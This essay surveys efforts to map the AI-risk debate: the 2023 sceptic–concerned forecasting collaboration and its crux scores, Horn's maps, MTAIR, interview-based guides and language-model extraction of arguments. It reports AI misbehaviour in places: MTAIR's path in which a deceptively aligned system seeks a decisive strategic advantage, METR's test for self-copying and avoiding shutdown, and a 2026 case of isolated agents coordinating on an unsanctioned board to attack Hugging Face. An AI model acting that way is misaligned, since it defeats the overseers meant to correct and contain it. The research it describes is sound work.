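In the first pair, Q is that the US government will require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. Bob and Alice are 70 points apart on Q, but learning the answer would not change either's estimate of C. In the second, Q is that AI will cause an enormous jump in economic growth by 2030. This Q is a double crux because they disagree about whether it will happen but agree about what it would mean for C. Once they learn the answer, they will either both put C at 90% or both put it below 1%.

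The organiser can leave out one of the questions and calculate its answer with the formula. If someone puts C at 20%, Q at 35%, and C at 28% if Q is true, their probability for C if Q is false must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%. The organiser can also use the formula to find inconsistent answers. For example, a person who puts C at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

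### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The fullest use of this test on AI risk is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament that preceded it. In that tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk.

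For the second attempt, the institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. In the tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

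The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and related material on AI risk. Both groups then debated on a moderated forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

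| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of catastrophe, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Nobody tracked a similar group that made forecasts without the discussions, so the effect of the discussions is unknown.

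Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the first report's subtitle referred to the method's "potential and pitfalls".

### How much a question is worth

The researchers scored each question in two ways. The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn about C from the answer to Q. It starts from a standard measure of the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

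D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is then the average distance the person expects to move:

VOI = P(Q) × D(P(C | Q), P(C)) + P(not Q) × D(P(C | not Q), P(C))

For the person above who went from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%, this comes to 0.0045 with base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether C will happen would be worth 0.217 to that person, so Q is worth about 2% of the maximum. The researchers report this percentage because someone who is almost certain has little left to learn, so the sceptics' raw scores would all be tiny. They used logarithms so that changes in probabilities near zero would still count.

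The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people would come on C if they learned the answer to Q. It is the gap between their probabilities for C now minus the expected gap after they learn the answer. If *a* and *b* are those probabilities, the gap is D(a, b) + D(b, a). A negative value means they expect to end up further apart. Since the two people usually disagree about how likely Q is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

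The study's best question for bringing the groups together concerned METR, an organisation formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. Two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question:

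| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is about 22%. Weighted by that probability, the two outcomes shrink the gap by an average of 5.35% on the logarithmic measure, or by about one percentage point.

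Even that overstates how much Yael and Blake agree about where things are heading. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance, and on that forecast her estimate after the answer arrives should still average 22.9%. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, so he expects Yael to come down by nearly two points. Yael expects Blake to rise by only about 0.004 points. The predicted convergence therefore comes mostly from Blake, the sceptic, expecting Yael to turn out to be wrong.

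### Each side has its own cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four into questions that got about an hour. These are the five that ranked highest for each group by median value of information, leaving out one question that ran to 2070:

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Worth to sceptics (% of maximum) | Worth to concerned (% of maximum) |
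|---|---|---|
| ***Sceptics' top five*** | | |
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Will top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100? | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Will an AI, on its own initiative, heavily influence a democratic election? | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Will a developer try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power? | 0.04 | 0.38 |
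| Will the US and China join a well-informed international AI safety body? | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| ***Concerned group's top five*** | | |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 0.00 | 2.43 |
| Will two major powers be formally at war for at least a year? | 0.00 | 2.04 |
| Will METR find the three dangerous abilities? (one-hour version) | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| The same question (ten-minute version) | 0.05 | 1.74 |
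| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment? | 0.01 | 1.51 |

No question is on both lists. Each side would learn most from seeing people it already trusts change their minds. The researchers think participants would treat such a change more as a sign of convincing new evidence than as a reason to defer. A facilitator who hears this kind of crux should ask what evidence might change those people's minds, because that evidence can go on the map.

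These percentages are low partly because they describe a typical participant's view of one shared question. Using each participant's own best question instead, the median is 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. No question came close to settling the conclusion for most participants, which is unsurprising because the questions end in 2030 and the conclusion covers the period to 2100.

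Six questions scored zero for the median participant in both groups, including the one on safety testing and one about whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year. Sometimes the wording was the problem. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero, and one participant said that demonstrations wouldn't be very difficult to produce. A score applies only to the question as worded, so a group that gets zero should try another wording before dropping the subject.

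A disagreement is easier to miss when both sides give a claim the same probability but differ on how much it affects the conclusion. The concerned and sceptical groups both gave a 5% chance to a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, so the claim would look settled on a map of ratings. But if a solution appeared, the median concerned participant's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

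Bob and Alice's double crux also worked poorly with real people. A related question asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. For the median pair, learning the answer would widen the disagreement.

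This is partly because "if Q happens" can be read as a question about what Q would cause or about what Q would reveal about the world in which it happened. For example, strict new AI laws might reduce the danger, but they might also be a sign that something alarming had led to them. Most participants seem to have answered in the second sense, which is the right one for an argument map because the map treats Q as evidence. However, a government couldn't use those answers to decide whether to pass the laws.

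Conditional answers can also be unreliable. One question asked about two successive AI disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. On a nearly identical question with an hour to think, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. With 11 people on each side, few rankings held up when the researchers allowed for chance.

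### Did the two sides understand each other?

The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement: the sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, and they held different worldviews. They call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

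The evidence is a survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists match well. Both gave, as sceptical arguments, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. But the researchers compared the lists themselves, and they describe no blind test of whether a reader could tell the real sceptics from the imitators. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its opening claim, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may therefore have missed the direct reply to their own main argument, which was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

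Nobody asked participants during the project whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some people on both sides complained of misunderstandings.

Small changes of mind are common in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers, such as having learned when each side's theory holds. These answers are self-reported. The forecasts in the AI study are a more reliable record, and they hardly changed.

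### A longer horizon

The groups were much closer on whether AI will eventually do great harm. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
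| Any of them within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Adding the milder outcomes cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to about 5, but widens the difference from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline then narrows the gap by both measures. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

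In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may take much longer to improve than software. Societies may also decide not to deploy the most powerful systems, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the concerned group 4%. Nobody has tested whether these reasons actually led to the sceptics' estimates. They would still be good boxes for a map, because a group that argued only about "catastrophe by 2100" might never discover that much of its dispute was about speed.

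### The main questions in late 2026

The METR question was still open in October 2026, and METR does not appear to have concluded that any model can copy itself, support itself and survive an attempt to switch it off. That August, METR published an investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This shows that the agents got around their restrictions and coordinated, but not that they had all three abilities.

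The wording may cause trouble before 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study argued that, on one reading, one requirement is much harder than the others for a frontier model built for specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic called James pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. If similar projects reach different conclusions, a panel will have to decide.

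A yes would also move the median sceptic only from 0.1% to 1%. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would bring that person to about 9%, still less than half the concerned group's final median. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%, because some in that group would expect shorter timelines and others would be reassured that the tests had worked. The concerned group would become less worried if the answer was no.

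Another question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one Millennium Prize problem, according to The Next Web. If experts accept it as a solution, the question resolves yes. Based on the median answers from 2023, the sceptics would then put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group would be slightly *less* worried than if the problems had stayed unsolved.

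No one appears to have checked whether the 22 participants have since updated as they predicted. The study itself hints that such predictions may be unreliable. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially that same spring because policymakers had started paying attention.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, which gives neither group a reason to defer to the other. The result also provides little evidence about which group is right about 2100, because the two had often agreed about the near future.

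### Theory against precedent

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as good evidence, which no forecast for 2030 will settle. The sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many untested steps and to start from history, in which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and technologies have spread slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and thought that past frequencies were a poor guide to something so new.

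The concerned group also had a precedent. When humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Both sides accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are. The group can map both comparisons as separate reasons and then ask which one resembles AI more closely, which is a better question to argue about than whether to rely on theory or history.

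Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to read the difference. One said it was too early to call it a difference in worldview, since the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought it came from the group's position in the debate, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while the other side can point to the record. A third accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it.

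The third commenter's point is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within two years. A group could at least study the general claim about long arguments by collecting old multi-step predictions about technology, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and counting how many came true. The institute's researchers suggest similar work on whether the two camps differ in the same way on other subjects and whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy.

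Some of the conflict may come from expressing ignorance as a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and, for all you know, on three others. You could reasonably put your confidence that a star will come up at 1/6, counting only the star you know about, but answer 4/6 if asked whether one *could* come up. CSET calls these belief and plausibility, and argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried researcher who counts everything nobody has ruled out might be answering different questions. An organiser could ask for both numbers and see whether the camps are closer on each than they are on a single probability.

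### A small and unusual sample

Each group had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer and can shift when only one or two participants change their minds. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. The sceptics' initial estimates ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a 30-million-fold difference, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 250.

Recruitment also shaped the result. Staff at Open Philanthropy recommended or approved many of the concerned participants, and the organisers looked for people on both sides who would be collaborative. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the study can't separate doubts about AI risk from a generalist forecaster's habits of mind. The researchers present the preference for past frequencies over theory as part of a sceptical worldview, but one would also expect it from people selected for skill at short-term forecasting. A group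 of sceptical machine learning researchers might have raised technical objections and had quite different cruxes.

The reading was also uneven, since the sceptics had a reading list making the case for concern and the researchers describe no equivalent for the concerned group. This makes the sceptics' failure to change their minds more impressive, but the result is weaker evidence about whether the concerned group would have changed theirs if they had studied the opposing case as hard.

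### Adding cruxes to a map

A mapping workshop could use this test with little extra work. After the private ratings, the organiser picks about five boxes and asks each expert how likely the conclusion would be if each box were true. At ten minutes a box, five boxes take 50 minutes, and the organiser could send the questions out with the corrected map. The five should include one or two boxes that everybody rates low, because such a box can still be a crux, as the alignment question shows.

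The organiser should then keep a separate list of cruxes for each camp. Opposed pairs can work together on any question that is on both lists. If a question is on only one list, the answer would not much change the other camp's view, and that camp will learn more from asking why it matters to their opponents. In a chain such as Carlsmith's, every premise is necessary to the conclusion, so anyone who gives the conclusion a substantial probability should drop to zero on learning that a premise is false. The test is therefore more informative for separate reasons and outside evidence than for the premises of such a chain.

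It also helps to put two versions of the conclusion at the top of the map, one with a near deadline and the other with a distant deadline. Some experts who reject the first will probably accept the second, and the group can then look for the premises that lead them to expect the same harm centuries later.

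## Large maps of the AI risk debate

A one-day workshop can map one claim in about 30 boxes. Several groups have tried to map a whole debate, which can take hundreds of boxes and years of work. The experts can't all meet for that long, so a few people read the experts' work or interview them and draw the map on their behalf.

### Whether computers can think

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would talk about machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Horn (1998), in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, imagines Turing coming back to life and asking how the argument had gone. To answer him, someone would have had to send him to almost 300 journals and books. Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, adds that the scattered literature made the debate seriously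 difficult to follow even for advanced researchers, since few know every discipline involved.

Horn's team made seven large printed maps. Yoshimi (2004), who worked on the maps, describes the process in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*. Between 1992 and 1997, the team read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. They sorted the arguments into 77 regions with titles such as "Can Computers be Creative?" They used only published work and kept close to the authors' wording.

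Each box on these maps summarises a whole argument, and each arrow means "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as". Horn often left an argument's premises inside its box to avoid a tangle of arrows. The reader can therefore see that somebody disputed an argument, but may have to read the box to find out which premise they attacked. Yoshimi notes that every box could open into its own argument map, which would make the whole map a graph of graphs.

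The team had 801 arguments, so it needed a rule for what counts as a reply. Yoshimi's version has three conditions: the second argument's conclusion must contradict some statement in the first, the second must be relevant to the first, and its author must have meant it as a reply. The test for relevance is to turn the first claim into a question and see whether the second argument tries to answer it. For example, if someone argues that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, a critic might reply that computers can't think because they can't be creative. That reply doesn't address the question "Can computers that pass the Turing test think?", so it belongs under the broader claim that computers can think. A mapper in a live workshop could use the same test.

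The maps revealed some positions that many authors attacked and hardly anyone had explicitly defended. The team put these in "focus boxes" without an author. The maps also showed where each line of argument had stopped, so a student could look for a reply that nobody had made. One graduate student in philosophy told Horn that the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. Many scholars were less satisfied and asked what the answer was, because the maps were designed not to evaluate the arguments.

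No updated edition appears to have followed, but others reused the material. The Open University's *Work on Robert Horn’s “Great Debate” Map* describes a few weeks' work on rebuilding the map in a program called ClaiMapper.

### A diagram of key hypotheses

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, drew a much smaller diagram of what AI safety researchers disagree about. They based it on recent writing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. Eight people commented on drafts.

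The main boxes are questions. One is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing its own goals or like a collection of specialised services. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" run from the questions to other questions, scenarios and research approaches. Readers who expect a goal-directed agent can follow the arrows towards research that aims for something close to a proof of safety, while those who don't will find more support for building systems gradually and correcting mistakes along the way. The arrows stand for evidence or loose relations, so readers don't have to accept a conclusion just because an arrow leads to it.

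Unlike a list of premises, this layout connects abstract disagreements to what people choose to work on. But the questions cover less than they appear to, because Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. These included orthogonality, the claim about intelligence and goals that Müller and Cannon questioned two years later. Omitting such premises saves space, but it works only for readers who also accept them.

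A commenter noticed that the diagram also had no box for whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. Shah, one of the two people who drew it, had already said elsewhere that they probably would be, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else. The commenter thought many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would disagree. The person who replied agreed that the question was a crux.

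Another commenter asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted. The person who replied gave a plausible explanation but admitted that, after a few months and without detailed notes, they were unsure of the original reason. They also said that another arrow, suggested by the commenter, represented too weak a connection to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". This limit is sensible, but it means that an arrow may be missing either because there is no connection or because there was no room for it.

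### MTAIR and one path to catastrophe

Cottier later joined the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, which also produced the card-sorting exercise. The project began with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and continued with volunteers and grants. The project's introduction lists 16 team members. They worked mainly from the literature and their own understanding, with comments from outside researchers. In 2021 they began publishing the model in a series of posts, where they asked readers to point out missing cruxes. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report.

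In MTAIR, a node is a hypothesis or a quantity, and an arrow means that information about one node changes the probability of the next. MTAIR is therefore closer to a Bayesian network than to an argument map. It groups related nodes into modules, each with its own diagram.

*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the project's posts, makes it possible to trace a path from an assumption to a catastrophe:

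1. Training produces a system with an objective of its own. The system performs well in training so that developers will deploy it and it can then pursue that objective. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.
2. Such a system is more likely to seek influence by manipulating people or acquiring resources, although it might stop once deployed.
3. A system that seeks influence will pursue a decisive strategic advantage if it can get one. This means enough power to neutralise any opposition.
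4. Whether it can get one depends on other modules, such as how fast the economy grows after advanced AI arrives and whether governments or rival systems intervene.
5. If the leading AI project gains this advantage and is misaligned, the model counts the result as an existential catastrophe.

Deceptive alignment affects step 5 in a second way. People are less likely to notice a deceptive system's misbehavior and correct it, so the project is more likely to be misaligned. Multiplying the overall chances of the two outcomes would therefore understate the risk, as it did in the example about how competently governments and companies handle AI. MTAIR avoids this error by giving the shared cause its own node, much as Carlsmith proposed.

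Some modules turn a vague idea into something the software can calculate. Nobody knows how much power a decisive advantage takes. The team used half of the world's economic output as an upper limit, since people have taken over countries with a much smaller share of the country's wealth. A project that starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles every two months, while everyone else's output stays constant, would pass half after ten doublings, or 20 months. It would reach that point before its rivals caught up if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a one-year lead.

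### Why the team wanted probabilities as well

The team wanted a model that could help people make decisions, for example by showing whether an approach to alignment would still be worth pursuing if computer hardware improved faster than expected. Arrows that only mark one claim as relevant to another can't show this. But many of the disputes are conceptual, and asking experts for a number would hide them.

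The team's example is an argument about computing power. If AI needs about as much as a human brain, there may already be enough. Critics reply that training an AI system is more like evolving a brain than running one, and that enough computing power for that is 30 years away. Others answer that engineers need less than evolution did because they can optimise directly for their goal. Two people could agree on every measurement and still make forecasts decades apart because they use different comparisons. If the choice of comparison is a node in the map, someone who is 60% confident in the first can weight the two forecasts 60/40, and someone else can change those weights without changing the rest of the map.

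When the model is complete, the software is supposed to draw a value for each input from the experts' estimates, follow the arrows to calculate an outcome, and repeat this many times. The share of runs that end in catastrophe is the estimated probability of catastrophe. The team also planned to include doubts about the whole exercise, such as whether long-term forecasts are reliable and whether the model has the right structure.

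Those doubts can make the result less certain, but they can't add a missing arrow or reverse an arrow's effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, for example, some participants thought explosive economic growth would increase the danger and others thought it would reduce it. A model of that debate needs both versions of the arrow and a way to switch between them, because averaging them would produce a weak effect that neither group believes in.

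The most useful gap MTAIR found may be in safety research. The team tried to model how each research agenda would reduce risk, but reported that they had not yet worked out how this would happen for many of them. They also listed faults in their account of failure. Its logic was too binary, it ignored recovery from a temporary loss of control, and it left out worlds in which only some systems are aligned.

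The model was harder to maintain than to draw. Englander, one of the project's leaders, commented that the team had not got to much of the quantitative work or the formal collection of experts' judgements. The 2022 report describes software that can take probabilities, but no complete set of expert estimates appears to have followed. The team used a commercial program, Analytica, whose free version can edit only small models, so most outsiders could view the full model but not change it. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* is an attempt to build models of this kind automatically.

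### Starting from interviews

AI Risk Discussions began with interviews that Vael Gates conducted with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates asked for their views on the future of AI and their responses to arguments that it might be dangerous. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The project's website has 83 anonymised transcripts and an analysis of their common themes.

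Lukas Trötzmüller turned the material into an interactive guide, adding arguments from 22 interviews with members of the effective altruism movement who were sceptical about AI risk or about working on it. Its five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, AI systems' incentives, ways AI might be dangerous, and work on safety. Each chapter starts with an argument. A reader who disagrees picks an objection, reads a possible reply, says whether it is plausible and returns to the chapter. Only the chapter on dangers has no counterarguments. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

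Each page of the guide is a claim, and each link leads to an objection or a reply. Readers see only the branch they choose, which suits people who would never study a poster with hundreds of boxes. The drawback is that no one is there to respond to a reader's own objections. In a workshop, a participant can say "that isn't my objection" and the mapper can change the box. Readers can comment on the guide, but their comments don't change the path through the argument. Gates and Trötzmüller worried that offering fixed options and then arguing against each at length might make some people more resistant. Trötzmüller also thought parts of the argument needed more rigour.

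The team let the AI safety question-and-answer site Stampy reuse the text. There does not appear to have been a second round of interviews.

### Extracting claims from everything

The Society Library, a non-profit organisation founded by Jamie Joyce, tries to collect every argument it can find on a social or political question, from all sides. Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field* summarises a talk in which Joyce proposed doing this for AI safety. The library's staff would extract arguments, claims and evidence from many kinds of media, break the arguments down into steps that lead to a conclusion, and display the result so that newcomers could learn the field quickly. Joyce said it was difficult to reconstruct a chain of reasoning from ordinary language and to connect premises that mean the same thing in different words.

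The library announced in March 2023 that it was mapping AI safety. *Society Library Seeking Contributions for Canonical AI*, a forum post by an admirer, passed on a request for papers, articles, positions and even group chats. Horn excluded such informal sources because they were too short-lived and the views in them were still developing. The library's choice makes more sense for AI risk, since experts test many of their ideas in conversation long before they publish them. But people may not want their jokes or tentative thoughts from a chat kept in a permanent database.

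No finished AI safety map from the library appears to be available. An earlier kind of project gives an idea of the work involved. In *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, Joyce says the team spent thousands of hours drawing a graph of a nuclear policy debate by hand.

### What goes wrong as a map grows

Duplicate claims are the first problem. Checking every pair of Horn's 801 arguments for duplicates would take 320,400 comparisons, or 890 hours at ten seconds each. Comparing arguments only within their own region would cut the work to about ten hours if the 77 regions were equally large, but it would miss duplicates in different regions, such as an argument that appears under both creativity and consciousness. When Horn's team found several versions of an argument, they usually kept the earliest or the best known, but they kept more than one if the versions differed enough or drew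 separate replies.

The opposite problem arises when one claim supports several arguments. On Kialo, a public debate site, people add points for and against a claim, and then points for and against those, so the debate branches like a tree. In a strict tree, each claim sits under just one other. "Some AI systems will deceive their testers" supports both "testing can't prove that a system is safe" and "developers won't correct a misaligned system in time", so the mapper has to copy it. Someone may then refute one copy and leave the other unchallenged. The number of copies can also grow quickly. Suppose a claim supports two others, which both support a fourth, and this diamond shape repeats ten times up the map. A graph, which lets a claim sit under several others, needs 31 boxes, but in a tree the bottom claim alone would appear 1,024 times.

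A graph stores each claim once and draws several arrows from it, but the arrows cross, which makes them harder for readers to follow than the branches of a tree. As a compromise, MTAIR used aliases, which are on-screen copies that link back to the original node. Aliases keep the copies consistent, but they caused some minor confusion because Analytica sometimes drew a two-way arrow between modules when the influence ran only one way.

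A large map doesn't fit on a screen at a readable size, so people see only part of it at a time. A partial view can mislead readers if it includes an objection but leaves out the reply. Small arrowheads at the edge of MTAIR's diagrams mark connections to nodes elsewhere, so readers can at least tell that something is missing. In an argument map, it would help to show how many replies to each objection are hidden.

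Debategraph, a public platform launched in 2008, lets many people edit the same map of a policy issue, and its own *Can computers think?* map credits Horn as an inspiration. Shared editing keeps a map current, but it can make ratings out of date. Suppose 12 experts rate the claim that an AI system will survive attempts to shut it down "for at least 30 days", and an editor later changes 30 to three. The ratings then apply to a claim that is no longer on the map. Each rating therefore needs to refer to a numbered version of the box, and each arrow needs a dated sentence explaining why it is there, which would have taken about ten words for Cottier and Shah's forgotten arrow.

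Finally, the text in a map's boxes can become outdated. In 2019 Cottier and Shah wrote that AI systems generally lacked broad capabilities. Language models have since made that description out of date, although the question in the box, whether AI will develop as a collection of services, is still open. A map's record of people's opinions can become outdated too. Horn recorded a change of mind only if the author published it, so someone who quietly gave up an argument would still appear to hold it.

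Software can follow the arrows from a changed box and flag for review everything that depends on it. This works well when a study turns out to be flawed and only three claims rely on it. If the changed box is near the start of a model like MTAIR, the software might flag half the model, and a volunteer would probably ignore the warning.

### Maps about experts and maps by experts

None of these projects had the opposing sides draw the map together. They differ in how much the people on the map could influence it:

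| Map | Whose views it records | How those people could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Horn's maps | Over 380 published authors | By publishing a new position before the maps went to print |
| Cottier and Shah | Mainly AI safety researchers | By commenting on a draft or on the post |
| MTAIR | Mainly writers on AI risk | By giving feedback to the team or commenting on a post |
| AI Risk Discussions | AI researchers and sceptical effective altruists | By commenting on a page of the finished guide |
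| Society Library | Anyone whose arguments the staff find | By suggesting sources |

A small team has several advantages. It can apply the same rules to every box, give a junior researcher's argument as much space as a famous one's, and include arguments from people who are dead or would never come to a workshop. It can also remove duplicates, a tedious job that busy experts would not welcome.

However, a team that works from documents can only map what people wrote down. MTAIR relied on the literature, while *Big Picture AI Safety* says it interviewed experts partly because many views exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Horn's rules left out even more by excluding tentative arguments, on the grounds that a mapmaker wouldn't draw a lake that "may exist". Tentative arguments about AI risk are often the honest ones, so a map that omits them will make the experts look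 more certain than they are.

Experts who draw the map themselves can correct such mistakes, but they overlook things too. Cottier and Shah knew the field well, but commenters had to point out an important crux they had missed. Gates's interviews with a random sample of conference authors were better for finding objections that safety researchers overlook, though the interviewees responded to arguments Gates had chosen and didn't see how their answers fitted together.

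Nobody seems to have compared maps of the same debate made by a small team and by a group of opposed experts. Until someone does, the sensible course is for a small team to draw and maintain the map and for each expert to check their own part. Checking need not take long. Horn mapped 801 arguments, about two per author, so each living author could have checked a summary of their own work in ten minutes.

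## Using language models to draw the map

Horn's team took five years to read the debate over whether computers can think and turn it into maps. A language model can draft a map of a paper in minutes, which would let a small team cover far more than it could read. The drafts contain mistakes, however, and a neat diagram makes them easy to miss. For each job that a model can take over, someone still has to check the result:

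| Job | What the model produces | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | A list of conclusions and the reasons for them | Whether the speaker made each claim, and whether it was a conclusion or a reason for one |
| Proposing implicit premises | A premise that would complete the argument | Whether the speaker accepts it |
| Merging duplicates | Groups of boxes that seem to make the same claim | Whether the same evidence would settle them all |
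| Naming cruxes | Questions that seem to divide two people | Whether an answer would change either person's conclusion |

### Turning interviews into arguments

The largest attempt on AI risk is *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong. Their revised version of September 2026 covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews that typically last two to three hours, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The procedure has four steps:

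1. Models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. From each summary, they extract the guest's conclusions, the premises under each one and the links between them.
3. A program checks the format, for example that every premise connects to a conclusion, and sends faulty chains back for repair.
4. Models sort the conclusions by topic and label each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.

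For the steps that need a language model, DeepSeek and Claude models work separately, then GPT-4.1 compares their answers and writes the final version. This protects against one model's quirks, but not against mistakes that all three tend to make.

The procedure produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. A typical chain has five premises, and the models sort premises into five kinds. The examples below paraphrase premises from the study:

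| Kind | Example | Share left implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 9.1% |
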